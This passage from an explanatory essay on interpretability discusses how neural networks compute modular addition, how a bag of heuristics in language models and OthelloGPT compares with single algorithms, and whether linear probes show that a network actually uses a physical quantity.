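This factor is small when the two points are nearly opposite. The next table gives its value for four sums that all equal 2 modulo 7:

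| Sum | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 6 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 4 + 5 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

Each frequency is weak for some pairs, but the simplified transformer compensated with other frequencies that are strong for those pairs. When the researchers kept only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the standard transformer got every sum right. When the researchers isolated a circle in the simplified transformer, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

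### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. It compares that algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which, for instance, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 together identify any number from 0 to 90. If the remainder is 3 after division by 7, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it is also 10 after division by 13, the number must be 10, because no other number in that range meets both conditions.

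In their account, a neuron that follows a wave does something similar but less exact. It is active only for answers near the peaks of its wave, and neurons with other frequencies are active for other sets of answers. The right answer stands out because it is in all of these sets.

The number of frequencies needed should then grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues proved that a network with m randomly chosen frequencies separates the right answer from every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

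m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, six frequencies are enough for n = 113 and thirteen for n = 1,000,000. The first value is close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. When McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same team, examined two trained transformers that Zhong, Liu and colleagues had released. In both, the inputs to the neurons after the attention step formed the same flat disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

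This is good evidence that the two networks start in the same way, but they may still differ later on. Zhong, Liu and colleagues had measured how little the score of the right answer depends on the difference between a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.17 for the network they called a pizza and 0.85 for the one they called a clock. Whether we count one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail we include. The abstract version of McCracken and colleagues includes little detail about how the neurons compute which answers get higher scores, so very different calculations can fit it. The dispute doesn't affect the question of one law or many, because the clock and the pizza each apply one rule to every pair.

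The number of neurons involved isn't a good guide either. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31 and changed only how strongly training adjusted each neuron. They measured the effective number of neurons as

(sum of the neurons' output strengths)² / (sum of the squared strengths)

which equals the actual number if all are equally strong. With ordinary training, the effective number was about 154 out of 256. When every neuron received an equally strong training signal, it was 254. Both networks used the same trigonometric method, with 99.8% and 97.6% accuracy on unseen pairs. The more widely spread versions also withstood the deletion of neurons better, so an ablation can have different effects on two networks that use the same rule.

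### Collections of narrow rules

Studies of language models and of networks trained on the board game Othello have reported something much closer to a patchwork. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each respond to a pattern in the numbers and raise the probability of answers that fit it. An unordered combination of these neurons accounts for most of the models' correct answers. The paper classifies one neuron as responding to the result 5 and to results from 4 to 6. This neuron most strongly promotes 5, 005 and 05, followed by 948 and 891, which have no obvious connection with 5.

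For Othello, jylin04 and colleagues (2024) reported similar results in a forum post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. They found evidence that a transformer trained on lists of moves works out the state of the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. One such rule might be that if Black has just moved to A4, White holds B4 and Black holds C4, then the piece on B4 turns black. The game's own rules are the same for every row, column and diagonal, but a collection like this needs a separate rule for each place. The researchers could not rule out that the network also had a single short algorithm.

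Later work on language models makes the contrast with modular addition less clear. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three medium-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched along a line. They argue that the models add using a version of the clock algorithm and support this with interventions on the helix.

The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that follows a wave with a period of 10 is most active for numbers that end in a particular digit, such as 5. One researcher could list it as a narrow rule for answers that end in 5, while another could count it as one point on a circle. To decide between the accounts, we'd have to look at the neurons as a group. If they follow waves of the same period with regularly spaced peaks, one formula describes them all. If each has its own irregular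 list of favoured numbers, as the one that promotes both 5 and 948 seems to, the formula would need many exceptions.

### When narrow parts add up to one law

A collection of separate rules can produce an exact law. Suppose a network has ten neurons for the tens digit of a sum and ten for the last digit. For 47 + 18, one neuron raises the scores of all answers from 60 to 69 and another raises the scores of all answers ending in 5, so 65 scores highest. If every neuron responds correctly to every pair of numbers, the twenty neurons together give the right result for all sums up to 99, although none of them can add by itself.

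This network fits the definition of following a coherent law over that range, because a single function gives all its outputs. So a patchwork of parts can still produce consistent behaviour. But the parts suggest where that behaviour may fail. This network has no part for the hundreds digit, so it can't give the right answer to 60 + 50, although the law of addition also covers that sum.

This weakness doesn't show in modular addition, because a network that gets all 12,769 pairs right has no other pairs to fail on, however it computes its answers. With orbits, an internal patchwork that doesn't affect the network's predictions for familiar stars could greatly affect its predictions for a star of 20 solar masses.

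A network can also follow different procedures that always give the same output. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) developed a way to describe such networks in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. When no single algorithm matches a network on all inputs, they combine several and assign different inputs to different algorithms.

Adding three numbers shows why this may be necessary. A network could add the first two numbers and then the third, or add the last two and then the first. Both procedures give 9 for 2 + 3 + 4, but we can tell them apart by intervening on the network. With 5 + 6 + 1 as a second input, we can copy the sum of its first two numbers, 11, into the place where the network seems to hold the corresponding sum for 2 + 3 + 4. A network that uses the first procedure should now answer 11 + 4 = 15. If it uses the second procedure for 2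 + 3 + 4, we should instead be able to copy the sum of the last two numbers, 7, and get 2 + 7 = 9.

Pîslar and colleagues tested the approach on a small language model, GPT-2, after fine-tuning it on two simple tasks. A combination of algorithms described the model better than any single one. The researchers also describe a trade-off between how accurately an algorithm matches the network and how many inputs it covers. With enough algorithms and a free choice of inputs for each, we could describe almost any network, so the choice of which algorithm applies to which input should follow a simple rule that also works for new inputs.

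The orbit transformer could be a case of this kind. It might calculate the force when it has seen only a few positions and fit an ellipse once it has seen many. Both methods give the same answer on an undisturbed orbit, so its predictions would follow one law even though its internal procedure changed.

### Containing a quantity and using it

Interventions can also show whether a network uses a quantity that a linear probe has found in it. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) tested this on networks that predict physical systems.

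One of their networks predicted the motion of a pendulum from its angle and speed. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the activations with an R² of 1.00. The researchers then ran the network on two different states and copied the energy value found by the probe from one run into the other. The correlation between the change in energy and the change in the predicted next state was −0.01, about what they would expect if the network didn't use the energy.

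They then trained a small additional output on the same unchanged activations to report the energy or a related quantity, such as the highest point of the swing. When they copied the energy value again, this output changed as expected. They repeated the test on other systems, including Poseidon-B, a large network for simulating fluids:

| System | Quantity | Probe R² | Correlation for the next state | Correlation for the added output |
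|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Central force | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Planetary orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Poseidon-B | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

Liao and Cao conclude that whether a network uses a quantity depends on what training rewards. Their results give good reason not to treat a successful probe as proof of use, but they are weaker evidence for this broader claim. The added output was trained to depend on the energy, so its response to a change in the energy was to be expected. That response doesn't show that the original network would have used the energy under different training.

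The correlation near zero has another possible explanation. A pendulum with more energy moves faster, but sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, so changes in its predicted velocity could cancel out in the correlation even if the energy affected every prediction. Liao and Cao also changed only one combination of activations at a time, and they acknowledge that a network may store the same quantity in several combinations.

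Some of the reported numbers need checking as well. One correlation is −1.02, which is impossible. For waves, a table lists an R² of 0.99 for the probe, but the text gives only 0.13 for the network that predicted the next state.

In another experiment, twelve networks could solve a task using either a relevant quantity or a misleading shortcut. A probe recovered the quantity perfectly from all twelve, yet on unfamiliar data six were right 14% of the time and the other six were always right. The intervention test separated the two groups. Liao and Cao report a correlation of 0.97 between its result and accuracy, but this adds little to that finding because the groups were so distinct.

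The orbit transformer may still use the star's mass, despite these results. The network can predict the pendulum's next state without a separate value for the energy, because the energy follows from the angle and speed it already has. But the star's mass doesn't follow from the planet's position and velocity. Liao and Cao didn't test a quantity of this kind, since all their planetary orbits had GM = 1.

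The same test could help decide whether a network uses Newton's method or Kepler's, a question Liu and colleagues' probes did not settle. Researchers could copy the length of the ellipse from one orbit into another, then do the same with the force. If changing the length shifted the next position by the amount Kepler's laws require, and changing the force did not, that would be strong evidence that the network fits ellipses.
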